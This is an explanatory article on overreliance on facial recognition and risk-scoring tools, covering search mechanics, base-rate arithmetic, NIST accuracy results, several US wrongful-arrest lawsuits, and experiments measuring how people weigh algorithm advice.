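# Overreliance on AI identification and risk assessment tools in high-stakes decisions

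## What these tools report and what overreliance means

Overreliance on identification and risk assessment tools is the habit of giving a tool's output more weight in a decision than the evidence behind it supports. The tools take a face, a fingerprint, a DNA sample, a case file or a medical scan and return a match or a score. Police use them to find suspects, judges consult them before deciding whom to release ahead of trial, and radiologists use them to look for cancer. Many now use machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from large numbers of examples. But the problem is older. Courts relied too heavily on handwriting comparison in the 1890s and on an accounting system a century later.

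Facial recognition is the most familiar current case. About one in ten US police departments uses it, according to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. New York City's police made 2,878 arrests with its help in the first five years. The federation also counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests nationwide by March 2026. These two figures can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the nine include only the cases that came to light. Refusing to use a tool can also harm people. Police in New Delhi, for example, used facial recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children.

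### From a photograph to a list of candidates

Face recognition software is used for verification or identification. Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares two images to check whether they show the same person, as a passport gate does. Identification, or one-to-many search, compares a picture of an unknown person (the probe image) with a database of photographs (the gallery), which may hold mugshots, driving licence photos or pictures from the web. A search of ten million mugshots has ten million chances to confuse the person with somebody else, while a passport gate has one chance per traveller.

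*Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes the steps of a search. A detector finds the face in the probe image, straightens it and shrinks it, typically to a square between 112 and 256 pixels a side. Shrinking the image removes hairs and skin pores, and often the moles and small scars that let a human examiner rule somebody out. A neural network then turns the pixels into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on huge sets of labelled photographs until pictures of the same person give similar templates and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones.

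Next the software compares the probe's template with those in the gallery. It treats each template as a point in a space of many dimensions, measures the distance or angle between two points, and converts the result into a similarity score, where higher means more alike. No two photographs of a face are identical, so somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. With a higher threshold, the system gives fewer false positives but misses more of the people who are in the gallery.

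The choice of threshold matters a good deal. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's Rekognition, the software matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that the ACLU had left the threshold at its default of 80%, while the documentation recommended 99% for police work. That was a fair answer, but a police department that never changed the settings would also have been using the 80% threshold.

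Criminal investigators usually set the threshold to zero, so the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, ranked by similarity. This candidate list is full whether or not the wanted person is in the gallery. The National Academies point out that the false positive identification rate of the software alone (the share of searches for absent people that return any candidate) is then 100%. This design is deliberate, because an investigator with no other lead would rather look through 50 faces than none, and a true match with a middling score might be among them.

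That leaves a human reviewer to reject the wrong faces. If she wrongly accepts only 1% of the non-matching faces she sees, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance among 50 is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. This calculation, from the National Academies, assumes that the 50 judgements are independent and equally hard. In a real search, the error rate may be higher than 1% because the software picks faces that resemble the probe. The Federation of American Scientists adds that algorithms are now often more accurate than people, and that their mistakes fall on hard cases, where a human check may not catch them.

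Risk scores differ from face searches because they use facts about a person to predict an event that has not happened yet, such as a missed court date. Whether the man in the picture is the man in the mugshot is already settled, and somebody could in principle find out. If a tool gives a defendant a 30% risk of missing court, neither his appearance nor his absence shows that the score was wrong. One can check such scores only over groups, by asking whether about 30% of the defendants with that score missed court. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether he would have appeared. AI readings of scans are closer to identification, since a biopsy can often settle whether the disease was there.

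### Why a "93% match" is not a 93% chance of guilt

Suppose a search returns a man's mugshot with the label "93% match". The 93 is a score on a scale the developer chose, not a probability. The National Academies mention systems that score from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100, from 0 to 19,000 and from 2 to 3, and no standard governs what a given value means. A 93 might be very strong evidence from one product but indicate only an ordinary resemblance from another. Operators still treat the numbers as a measure of how strong the match is, which can bias whoever reviews the photographs. Even a perfect match would only establish that the man is the person in the picture, who may have been a bystander.

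A detective needs to know how often a candidate like this one turns out to be the culprit. That depends on how many innocent people the search returns and on the base rate, which here is the chance that the culprit is in the database.

Take a database of 10 million people and a threshold at which the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. Each search then yields 10 innocent candidates on average. Give the culprit an even chance of being in the database, and the software a 95% chance of finding him if he is. Each search then yields 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 culprits on average. Over many such searches, the share of candidates who are the culprit is

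0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 10) ≈ 4.5%.

So about 21 in every 22 candidates are innocent, even though a seller could truthfully say this software has a false match rate of 0.0001%. The 4.5% probability is an average over all candidates. The face at the top of the list is usually more likely to be the right person than the one at the bottom, by an amount that depends on the algorithm.

The result moves sharply with the size of the database:

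| People in the database | Innocent candidates per search | Culprits per search | Share of candidates who are the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 83% |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.475 | 32% |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.475 | 4.5% |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.475 | 0.5% |

The table slightly understates the share for big databases, because it sets the culprit's chance of being included at one half for every size, and a bigger database is more likely to include him. But even if he were certain to be among the 10 million, the share would only rise to 0.95 ÷ 10.95, or 8.7%.

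Corroboration, meaning evidence that does not derive from the tool's output, changes the candidate's chance of being the culprit much faster. Say the culprit drove off in an unusual model of car, and the candidate owns one. Suppose the real culprit would own that model 90% of the time (he might have borrowed the car) and an innocent candidate 1% of the time. The expected number of culprits falls from 0.475 to 0.43, the expected number of innocent candidates falls from 10 to 0.1, and the candidate's chance of being the culprit rises from 4.5% to 81%. A second independent fact of the same strength raises it above 99%.

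A witness picking the candidate out of a photo lineup is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search has already selected him for looking like the culprit. A witness with a good memory may well pick him whether he did it or not. If half of all innocent candidates would fool the witness, being picked raises the chance that he is the culprit only from 4.5% to about 8%. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested the effect with lineups in which the "suspect" was a lookalike from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images. Larger galleries made witnesses more likely to identify the wrong person, and more confident when they did. Police galleries can hold millions of images, far more than the experiment tested.

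### How accurate the leading face algorithms are

One false match in a million is a loose setting, and the best software does far better on good photographs. The main public evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers choose to submit. In its one-to-many results of 4 September 2026, leading algorithms missed about 0.05% of the people they should have found among 1.6 million mugshots (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*). At the threshold used, 0.3% of searches for people not in the set returned a false candidate. Each search makes 1.6 million comparisons, so that is roughly one false match per 500 million comparisons.

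With those figures and an even chance that the culprit is in the gallery, more than 99% of candidates are the right person, so a detective who ignored such a match would be making a serious mistake. That share falls when the base rate is lower. If a stadium ran the same system on a crowd in which one visitor in 1,000 was in the gallery, only about a quarter of its alerts would be right.

Accuracy falls somewhat with larger galleries and stricter limits on false positives. Biometric Update's trade press article *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* describes an algorithm from the vendor Idemia Public Security that ranked first on mugshots. The algorithm missed 1.11% of people in a gallery of 12 million when the false positive rate was 0.1%. The article also gives a miss rate of 0.05% for 12 million images, but omits the false positive rate needed to interpret it.

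All of these figures come from mugshots, with the subject facing the camera in decent light. Picture quality matters more than the choice among top vendors, as NIST's one-to-one results from October and November 2026 show. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* lists a best miss rate of 0.20% for pairs of mugshots, at a false match rate of one in 100,000. At the stricter rate of one in a million, the best miss rate was 0.14% for a visa photo against a border photo, but 3.72% for a picture from a self-service kiosk, where travellers may not look straight at the camera. (A September list in Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) has one outlier at 0.53% on kiosk pictures, with the rest of the field near 4%.) The same pattern appears in one-to-many searches,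 where Idemia's algorithm had a miss rate of 0.55% with webcam pictures, 4.74% with kiosk pictures and 7.50% with faces in profile.

A kiosk photo is still much better than the average frame from a shop's security camera. In one NIST demonstration, algorithms searched 12 million mugshots for the person in a heavily blurred photo. Most failed to find the right person, but one ranked the true match 16th and another ranked it 42nd. Those results are impressive for a search that large, and they help explain why investigators value the technology, but even the better list ranked 15 other people above the right one.

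The evidence on how poor pictures affect false positives is mixed. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with synthetic faces, found that blur and low resolution mainly caused misses. False positives were much rarer and peaked when the image was close to its original quality, though low contrast and high brightness could also produce many. But *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) warns that heavy blur or very low resolution can raise the rate of false identifications, and the National Academies also list very poor photographs as a source of spuriously high scores. The effect may depend on the algorithm. The disagreement matters less in a search without a threshold, because the search returns a full list of candidates even when blur has lowered the true match's score to the level of strangers' scores. What would have been a miss then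 becomes a list of wrong faces.

The software would be more useful if it could report when the wanted person is probably not in the gallery. Bhatta and Dhakal (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, propose a way to estimate this from the other photographs on file of the top-ranked person. If those also rank high, the match is more likely to be real, because a chance lookalike's other photographs should appear at scattered positions further down the list. They report that the method remains viable with blurred and low-resolution probes. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) finds that a check of this kind beats a score threshold, in tests that included probes with about five pixels between the eyes. The approach needs several photographs per person, so it is of little use for someone with only a single licence photo on file.

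Error rates also depend on who is in the picture. For the top algorithm in NIST's tests as of March 2025, the false match rate ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that ratios between such narrow groups are noisy. It also reports that Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a leading face recognition company, sees a difference of only about 1.5 times between racial groups in practice. Klare's company has a stake in the answer, but NIST's pictures come from different countries, with different cameras and some wrong labels, which may account for part of the gap. Even if the difference is only 1.5 times, a single false match rate like the one in the worked example is an average, and the true rate is higher for some people.

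NIST's one-to-many figures will soon need replacing. The agency closed that evaluation to new submissions on 30 October 2026 and planned to reopen it on 30 November with new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition identification tests reopen with new entry rules*.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means following a tool's output when the available evidence, including the tool's known error rate, did not justify it. Underreliance means rejecting a tool's output when following it would have led to a better decision. Both depend on what the person does with the output. A 4.5% chance is a good reason to check where a candidate was on the night of the crime, but not to arrest him. A detective who throws the list away unread has underrelied on it, and one who asks for a warrant based on the top name has overrelied on it.

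Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output and to discount or not seek contrary information. It is one cause of overreliance, but a heavy caseload or an office rule that staff must justify every departure from the score can produce the same behaviour. Psychologists divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the tool raised no alarm. A detective makes an error of commission if he arrests the top candidate even though a timesheet puts the man at work, and an error of omission if he drops a real suspect because the search did not return him. Errors of omission are easy to make because a missing match looks like evidence of innocence, even though a bad photograph can produce a low similarity score as easily as a different face can.

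Reliance on a tool is a behaviour, so it also differs from trust, which is an attitude. A judge may have little trust in a risk score and still follow it, because releasing a defendant against the score feels hard to defend if something goes wrong. A radiologist may rate a tool highly and still often overrule it. Questionnaires can measure trust, but reliance has to be measured from people's decisions, and researchers have formulas for estimating it from cases with known answers.

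A wrong outcome does not by itself prove overreliance. Suppose a scan-reading tool is right in 99% of cases, a doctor is right in 90% on her own, and she cannot tell which of the tool's readings are wrong. Over 1,000 patients, she makes 10 mistakes if she follows the tool and 100 if she relies on her own judgment. Each of the 10 will look like overreliance in hindsight, but following the tool was the right policy every time. Conversely, a detective who arrests a man solely because of his place in a candidate list has overrelied on the tool, even if the man is the culprit.

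## Arrests that followed a facial recognition match

On 17 September 2023, police in Reno, Nevada, took Jason Killinger, a UPS truck driver, to jail for trespassing after the Peppermill casino's facial recognition system matched his face to another man's. The casino had barred that man, whom the court papers call M.E., months earlier for sleeping on the premises.

The fullest account is *Complaint*, which Killinger's lawyer, Keyser-Cooper (2025), filed to open his civil rights suit. It gives one side's version, but much of it is time-stamped quotations from the arresting officer's body camera, which the defence can check against the video.

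### The casino's "100% match"

A guard greeted Killinger as "Mike" and asked for identification. Killinger showed a Nevada driving licence in his own name, and the guard apologised and backed off. Moments later other guards surrounded him, handcuffed him and took him to the security office, where, he alleges, they tried to make him admit to being M.E. His licence was a "Real ID", which Nevada issues only to people who appear in person with proof of identity and residence. He also had a debit card in his pocket, along with the Peppermill player's card he had handed to the dealer when he began playing that night. His vehicle registration, a pay stub and a union card were in his car.

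The guards told Officer Richard Jager that the software had given a 100% match. Jager compared Killinger's licence with a copy of M.E.'s and reasoned aloud that, since the match was real, the man must have shown false identification either when the casino barred him or now. He asked the police department to check both licences. Both were valid, and neither man had an arrest record. M.E.'s licence described a man five years older and 50 pounds lighter than Killinger, with hazel eyes instead of blue, and it had a different address and signature.

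That check ruled out a forged licence. Jager's next explanation was that Killinger had a "hookup" at the Department of Motor Vehicles who had registered him under two names. Jager told his supervisor, Sergeant Carl DeSantis, that Killinger might be who he said he was, but that he doubted it, partly because the casino's software was "pretty cool". DeSantis had already suggested arresting Killinger and checking his fingerprints.

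A fingerprint check was a sensible way to settle the question because it doesn't depend on the face. But the officers ran it after the arrest, though they could first have asked for the other documents or looked up the player's card. Jager booked Killinger as a "John Doe". According to Keyser-Cooper, Jager said he would have let Killinger go with a citation if Killinger had admitted to being M.E.

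Killinger spent about 11 hours in custody, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1311* (2025). The fingerprints confirmed his name, and the jail corrected its records. The prosecution continued, although nobody had ever barred him from the Peppermill. Keyser-Cooper alleges that Jager wrote in his arrest papers, knowing it was false, that Killinger had produced conflicting identification and had no documents to support his name.

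A lawyer in the city prosecutor's office could not confirm that Killinger was M.E. and sent the case to a detective, Monique Sheahan. Sheahan watched footage of the man who had received the trespass notice and saw that he was not Killinger. She also found no evidence of a conspiracy at the motor vehicle department. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* cites court records showing that the police ordered her not to write up her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. The charge was eventually dropped.

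Witnesses disagree about how often the casino's alerts were wrong. Its security director testified to a false positive rate of around 10%. A former security officer swore that up to half of the alerts during his shifts were false. He said that as many as a dozen false alerts a day had a score of 100%, and that some were for people who looked nothing alike. The director presumably also meant the share of alerts that were wrong, since a system that flagged a tenth of all innocent visitors would be useless to a casino.

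Even the director's figure was too low to justify the arrest. It implies a 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1, that the flagged man was M.E. before anyone checked his papers. An innocent lookalike would nearly always carry a valid licence in his own name. Suppose M.E. had a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding a second genuine licence under another name, which is generous to Jager's theory. The flagged man's licence would then reduce the odds to 0.009 to 1, a chance of less than 1%. If alerts were right 99 times in 100, the chance would still be about 9%.

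Jager took full responsibility at a deposition (sworn testimony before trial) on 22 January 2026, according to the amended complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. He testified that an arrest following a facial recognition match needed corroboration and that he had none. He also testified that the department's custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses as identification, and said he had made arrests of this kind before, possibly hundreds of them. The department had no policy on the technology. Filings by the city's lawyers suggest that officers thought the Peppermill's software "so reliable" that they asked the casino to help identify suspects.

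The casino has settled with Killinger. Burt (2026), in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance*, reports that in late March 2026 Judge Miranda Du let him add the city as a defendant for its poor training, and that in September the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, filed a brief supporting him. His lawyers have since asked the judge to find the city liable without a jury trial. An expert they hired argues that the arrest would have broken Nevada law even if Killinger had been M.E.

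### Robert Dillon and the photo line-up

Unlike Jager, who had the man in front of him, a detective in Florida identified a suspect he had never met. Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. He spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest. The account that follows is Dillon's, from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his suit against the police.

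An officer went to the restaurant, played the surveillance footage on a computer and photographed the screen with his phone. Dillon alleges that the police used these photographs as the probe image instead of a still from the video file. Photographing a screen adds glare, distorts the colours and loses detail, and the man's face was already turned to one side and partly in shadow. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and reported that Dillon was a "93% match on facial features". The sergeant allegedly left out how many candidates the search returned, what the others scored and how poor the pictures were.

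The search used FACES, a database run by the Pinellas County sheriff's office that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. At a false match rate of one in a million, searching that many images would produce about 38 false matches.

The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, called Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced Dillon was the man he was looking for. But the restaurant's manager had told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer. A search of licence plate reader records in January found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days either side. The plate search was fairly weak evidence that Dillon wasn't there, since readers miss cars and people borrow them. The manager's remark was much stronger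 evidence, because someone who lived 300 miles away was very unlikely to be a regular at that McDonald's.

Dillon alleges that O'Connell applied for the warrant without mentioning the phone call, the scar, the distance, the regular visits, the plate search or the quality of the photographs. The judge did read about the 93% match, and she read that the manager had picked Dillon out of a photo line-up.

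The manager picked Dillon's photograph from a line-up of six and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had been busy that night and had not followed the whole encounter, but she believed she knew the man by sight. In the application, O'Connell wrote that the manager had picked the same man the sergeant had identified with facial recognition. A judge would naturally read that as two pieces of evidence against Dillon.

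The software match and the line-up identification of Dillon were closer to one piece of evidence counted twice, because of how police build line-ups. They surround the suspect with "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent who resemble the suspect. Ordinarily, there is no reason to expect an innocent suspect to look more like the culprit than the fillers do. But the software had picked Dillon out of millions of images because he resembled the man in the footage. The fillers only had to resemble Dillon, so of the six people in the line-up, he probably looked the most like the culprit. Argueta and colleagues' experiment showed that witnesses do mistake such lookalikes for the culprit.

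A witness's identification is much weaker evidence when a face search found the suspect, as a made-up but plausible example shows. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit out of a line-up 60% of the time. If the police found an innocent suspect through a tip about his car, she picks him 6% of the time, so being picked multiplies the odds against a suspect by 10. If a face search found him, she might pick him 50% of the time, so being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.2. For a candidate who starts with a 4.5% chance of being the culprit, as in the earlier worked example, being picked raises that chance to about 32% in the ordinary line-up but only about 5% in the one that follows a face search.

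Dillon's lawyers say that more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests they know of involved such a line-up. The Jacksonville Beach police's written policy called search results "strictly investigative leads" and told officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination", but it did not explain what would count as one. O'Connell may well have thought that the line-up was the determination the policy required. The city does not comment on pending litigation, according to News From The States.

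### Angela Lipps and a result passed between agencies

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo and neighbouring West Fargo, North Dakota. Fargo police had no facial recognition software, but West Fargo police had a licence for Clearview AI, which searches photographs collected from the web. The software matched the woman to Angela Lipps of Elizabethton, Tennessee, about 1,200 miles away, and West Fargo police passed the match to Fargo police (Biometric Update, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Detective Lucas Heck of the Fargo police sought a nationwide warrant for Lipps.

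US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting for a neighbour. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota, according to *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy's summary of Fox News reporting and her fundraising page. Prosecutors dropped all eight charges on 24 December, after her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee. Her 163 days in custody are usually reported as six months. She alleges that she lost her home, car and belongings during that time.

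FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* describes charging documents that said the software had identified Lipps as the woman in the surveillance videos. But the match came from the photograph on a fake identity card, which West Fargo had submitted. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said in March 2026 that his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photos, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. Because the person pictured on a fake card may not be the person carrying it, as Zibolski pointed out, even a perfect match to the card would not have shown who was in the bank.

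In Jacksonville, a sex offender sent an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl two photographs he had copied from another man's Facebook page. The sheriff's office searched for the face in FACES, a facial recognition system, and arrested the man pictured, a supermarket assistant manager with two children, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. The software had correctly identified the man in the photographs, so a more accurate system would not have prevented his arrest.

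Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million in September 2026. She alleges that Heck never checked her travel or bank records and ignored a tattoo on her neck that the woman in the footage did not have. In its answer, described in Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, Fargo concedes that the department had no written policy on facial recognition and gave no training in its use. But the city denies that Heck presented the match as a positive identification or relied on it alone, and denies violating Lipps's rights.

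Fargo can also point out that other people made decisions in the case. Prosecutors asserted that there was probable cause (the evidence that US law requires for an arrest), a judge agreed, and Lipps contested her extradition, which lengthened her stay in jail, as FindLaw notes. Her resistance to extradition is a poor defence of the original warrant, since an innocent person has good reason to resist. In early December the city asked the judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

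### When an officer compares the faces

When accused of relying blindly on facial recognition, police often say that an officer compared the images and agreed with the match. In January 2026, police in England arrested Alvi Choudhury after an incorrect facial recognition match. After seeing the match, an officer had compared the images himself and concluded that Choudhury was the man in the footage. The force denied that the arrest was unlawful.

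That denial may be sound. English law lets an officer arrest someone if there are reasonable grounds for suspicion and the arrest is necessary, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. But the visual check may not have made the identification much stronger. Dillon's lawyers say an officer also visually confirmed a match before the arrests of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey in 2019 and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland in 2022.

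An officer who checks a match by comparing the two faces uses much the same information as the software, namely how alike they look. If the software has picked a lookalike, the officer will see the likeness too and learn almost nothing from it. The check would be weak even if the officer were not influenced by already knowing the software's answer. Experiments on face comparison have tested how much that knowledge sways people.

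An officer who looks carefully can still clear somebody by noticing details that the software discards or never receives, such as Dillon's scar, Lipps's tattoo and Killinger's weight. A clear difference of that kind can outweigh a high similarity score, while another opinion that the faces look alike adds little to the score. The officer should therefore look for reasons the candidate is the wrong person, using the best picture available and ideally before learning the score.

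### How a lead hardened into an identification

In these cases, people gradually came to treat a computer match as proof as the result passed from one person to the next. Nobody had to decide outright that it was proof, and most of the people who handled the result knew less about it than the person before them.

The problem began with the picture used for the search, which was a photograph of a screen or a fake identity card. The output didn't show this. The operator then reduced the results to one name. A list of 50 candidates makes it obvious that at least 49 are wrong, but a single name marked "93% match" looks like an identification. According to Dillon, O'Connell never saw the list or asked for it. In Reno, the police were even further removed from the search, because a private business ran it and a guard reported the result orally.

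Once facial recognition had given the police a name, they judged later evidence by how well it fitted that suspect. Jager had two valid licences and looked for a conspiracy that would explain both. O'Connell asked for the plate search, which was good police work, but he carried on when it found nothing. If it had placed Dillon's truck near the restaurant, he would surely have put that in his application. The search was a weak test because O'Connell let it count only against Dillon.

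Police then applied for a warrant based on the match. A judge usually sees only what the applicant includes, and may not learn that police ran a facial recognition search. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail after a 2021 arrest on Maryland warrants, and ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* alleges that the Maryland police concealed their use of facial recognition from the court. After a judge signs the warrant, officers elsewhere carry out the arrest without knowing the evidence. When Dillon protested, the deputy at his door replied that his own county was not running the investigation.

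At any of these points, the process could have stopped if someone had made a simple check that didn't rely on the face. Jager could have walked to the casino's gaming desk and looked up a player's card. Jacksonville Beach police could have asked McDonald's for the account behind the man's order, which he seems to have placed by phone app, or looked at older footage of a regular customer. Heck could have requested the bank records that later led to Lipps's release.

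### The argument that users are to blame

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, was a defendant in Dillon's original suit. It argued that its search results are never "matches", that an officer must establish probable cause by independent means, and that the wrongful arrest reflected "a people problem" rather than a software failure (Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*). Ann Liebschutz, a government affairs specialist interviewed in News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026), similarly argues that proper care over warrants would prevent these mistakes.

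The best support for this view is an allegation in Lipps's own suit that the West Fargo police reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. One of their captains reportedly called facial recognition "close to a last-ditch effort". If the allegation is true, two neighbouring departments had the same output and only one acted on it, so the difference cannot have come from the algorithm.

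How an officer uses a match depends a good deal on what his department and the search operator have told him. Jager followed his department's custom and his sergeant's advice. Fargo admits that it gave its detectives no training. Pinellas says it required Jacksonville Beach to train officers before they used FACES, but O'Connell received his result by email from a sergeant in another agency, so a rule about who may run searches may not have applied to him. According to O'Connell's notes, that sergeant called the result a match. The sergeant's boss, Sheriff T.K. Waters, has said he would throw out of his office anyone who brought him a facial recognition hit as probable cause. The sheriff's office still arrested the supermarket manager and Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man who spent nearly three months in jail over a stolen car before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

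User error mostly explains these arrests, but telling officers that a result is only a lead is not enough to prevent them, since the same error has recurred in Nevada, Florida and North Dakota. Under Fargo's temporary rules of March 2026, detectives need a commander's approval before a search and may no longer use another local department's system, only a state or federal one, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). Detroit and Indiana go further and forbid an arrest based only on a match followed by a photo line-up.

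Any assessment of these searches should also count the crimes they help police solve. Many of New York's 2,878 arrests must have been of people who had robbed or hurt somebody and whom no witness could name. The Nevada Independent's *Sparks is using facial recognition to fight shoplifting* reports that police in Sparks, next to Reno, defend using the technology against shoplifting as a way to bring offenders to justice while respecting privacy. The benefit is hard to measure, because not every arrest leads to a conviction and police would have found some of those people anyway. A better measure would compare how many similar crimes detectives solve with and without a search, and count the wrongful arrests in both groups. Witnesses and detectives also pick the wrong person without software, and a ban on face searches would bring back some of those mistakes.

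### Why counts of wrongful arrests differ

Published counts of Americans wrongly arrested after a face match range from nine to more than two dozen, all from 2026.

| Source | Date of count | Known wrongful arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | March 2026 | At least 9 |
| Biometric Update, on the Reno suit | After late March 2026 | At least 12, including Killinger |
| News4JAX, crediting Dillon's lawyers | June 2026 | More than two dozen since 2019 |
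| *First Amended Complaint* | July 2026 | 15 |
| Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy | September 2026 | At least 16 |

Part of the spread comes from delays in public reporting. Dillon's lawyers give the dates of the arrest and the first public report for 12 of the other cases. Half became public within eight months, but Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public, and Kimberlee Williams's took almost five. Any count therefore leaves out arrests that nobody has reported yet.

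The rest of the difference between the counts comes from different sources and different ideas of which arrests qualify. According to the lawyers' dates, 10 of those 12 arrests were public before March 2026, so the count of nine was already slightly low. Their list of earlier cases omits Killinger, although his arrest had been in the news for months. It includes Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville detectives arrested over a $50 drug sale in 2015 and who maintained that the match was false. The figure of more than two dozen is harder to explain, since the same lawyers counted 15 cases in their court filing a month later. The filing deserves more weight because it names its cases.

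These numbers can't be used to calculate an error rate, which would require knowing how many arrests followed a match and how many of those were wrongful. No national total of such arrests exists, and a wrongful arrest usually becomes known only when the person has a provable alibi, a lawyer and the will to go public. Someone who pays a trespassing fine to avoid a trial is unlikely to appear on any list. Nate Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer who represents Dillon, says police sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of the technology. Even Killinger's case might have left little trace, because Detective Sheahan was ordered not to write her report.

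The Reno case shows how the known total could be far too low. If the Peppermill's alerts were wrong 10% of the time and police made 100 arrests on them with no further check, about ten of those people would be innocent. The true figure may be much lower, since identity documents surely cleared many people before they were arrested. Killinger's lawyers also allege thousands of unlawful arrests in the city, but these need not all be mistaken identities, because an arrest without probable cause is unlawful even when the software has found the right person. Somebody would have to follow every search through to its outcome to learn the actual rate. Fargo's new rules at least require a commander to keep track of each search submitted.

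## Experiments in which people check a face-matching algorithm

Psychologists can test how a face-matching algorithm affects people's decisions by asking them to judge faces with and without its answer. Police records don't allow this comparison because they show only what an officer did after a face match. In most of these experiments, a volunteer looks at two photographs of strangers and decides whether they show the same person. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) puts the average person's error rate on standard tests at 20 to 30%, even with good pictures.

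### Measuring reliance from decisions

How much people say they trust the software is a poor guide to how much they will follow it. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, asked 56 Londoners ten questions about their trust in AI and compared the answers with how much an algorithm's help had improved their face matching. The correlation was −0.04, practically zero, though a sample of 56 could easily miss a weak correlation.

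Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, took 160 people's trust in the algorithm and subtracted their confidence in their own ability. The difference correlated with how much people improved at 0.32, compared with 0.18 for trust alone. Someone who trusts the software but trusts her own eyes more may still overrule it.

Experiments on reliance often have two stages. A volunteer answers alone, then sees the algorithm's answer and answers again. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace this approach to older studies of how people take advice from one another. The first answer is essential because a volunteer who agrees with the algorithm may have reached the same conclusion without it. If researchers counted only final agreement, they would record that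 as reliance.

If the answer is a number, one can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved towards the advice as a share of the full distance:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance that two photographs show the same man. The software gives an 80% chance, and she revises her estimate to 70%. Her weight of advice is (70 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the reviewer's first estimate equals the software's, because the formula then divides by zero.

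Whether a weight of 0.75 is too much depends on how accurate the reviewer is compared with the software. Suppose their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The weight on the software's estimate that minimizes the expected squared error is then the reviewer's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If her typical error is twice the software's, her variance is four times as large, and the best weight is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, and a reviewer who moves three-quarters of the way relies on the software too much.

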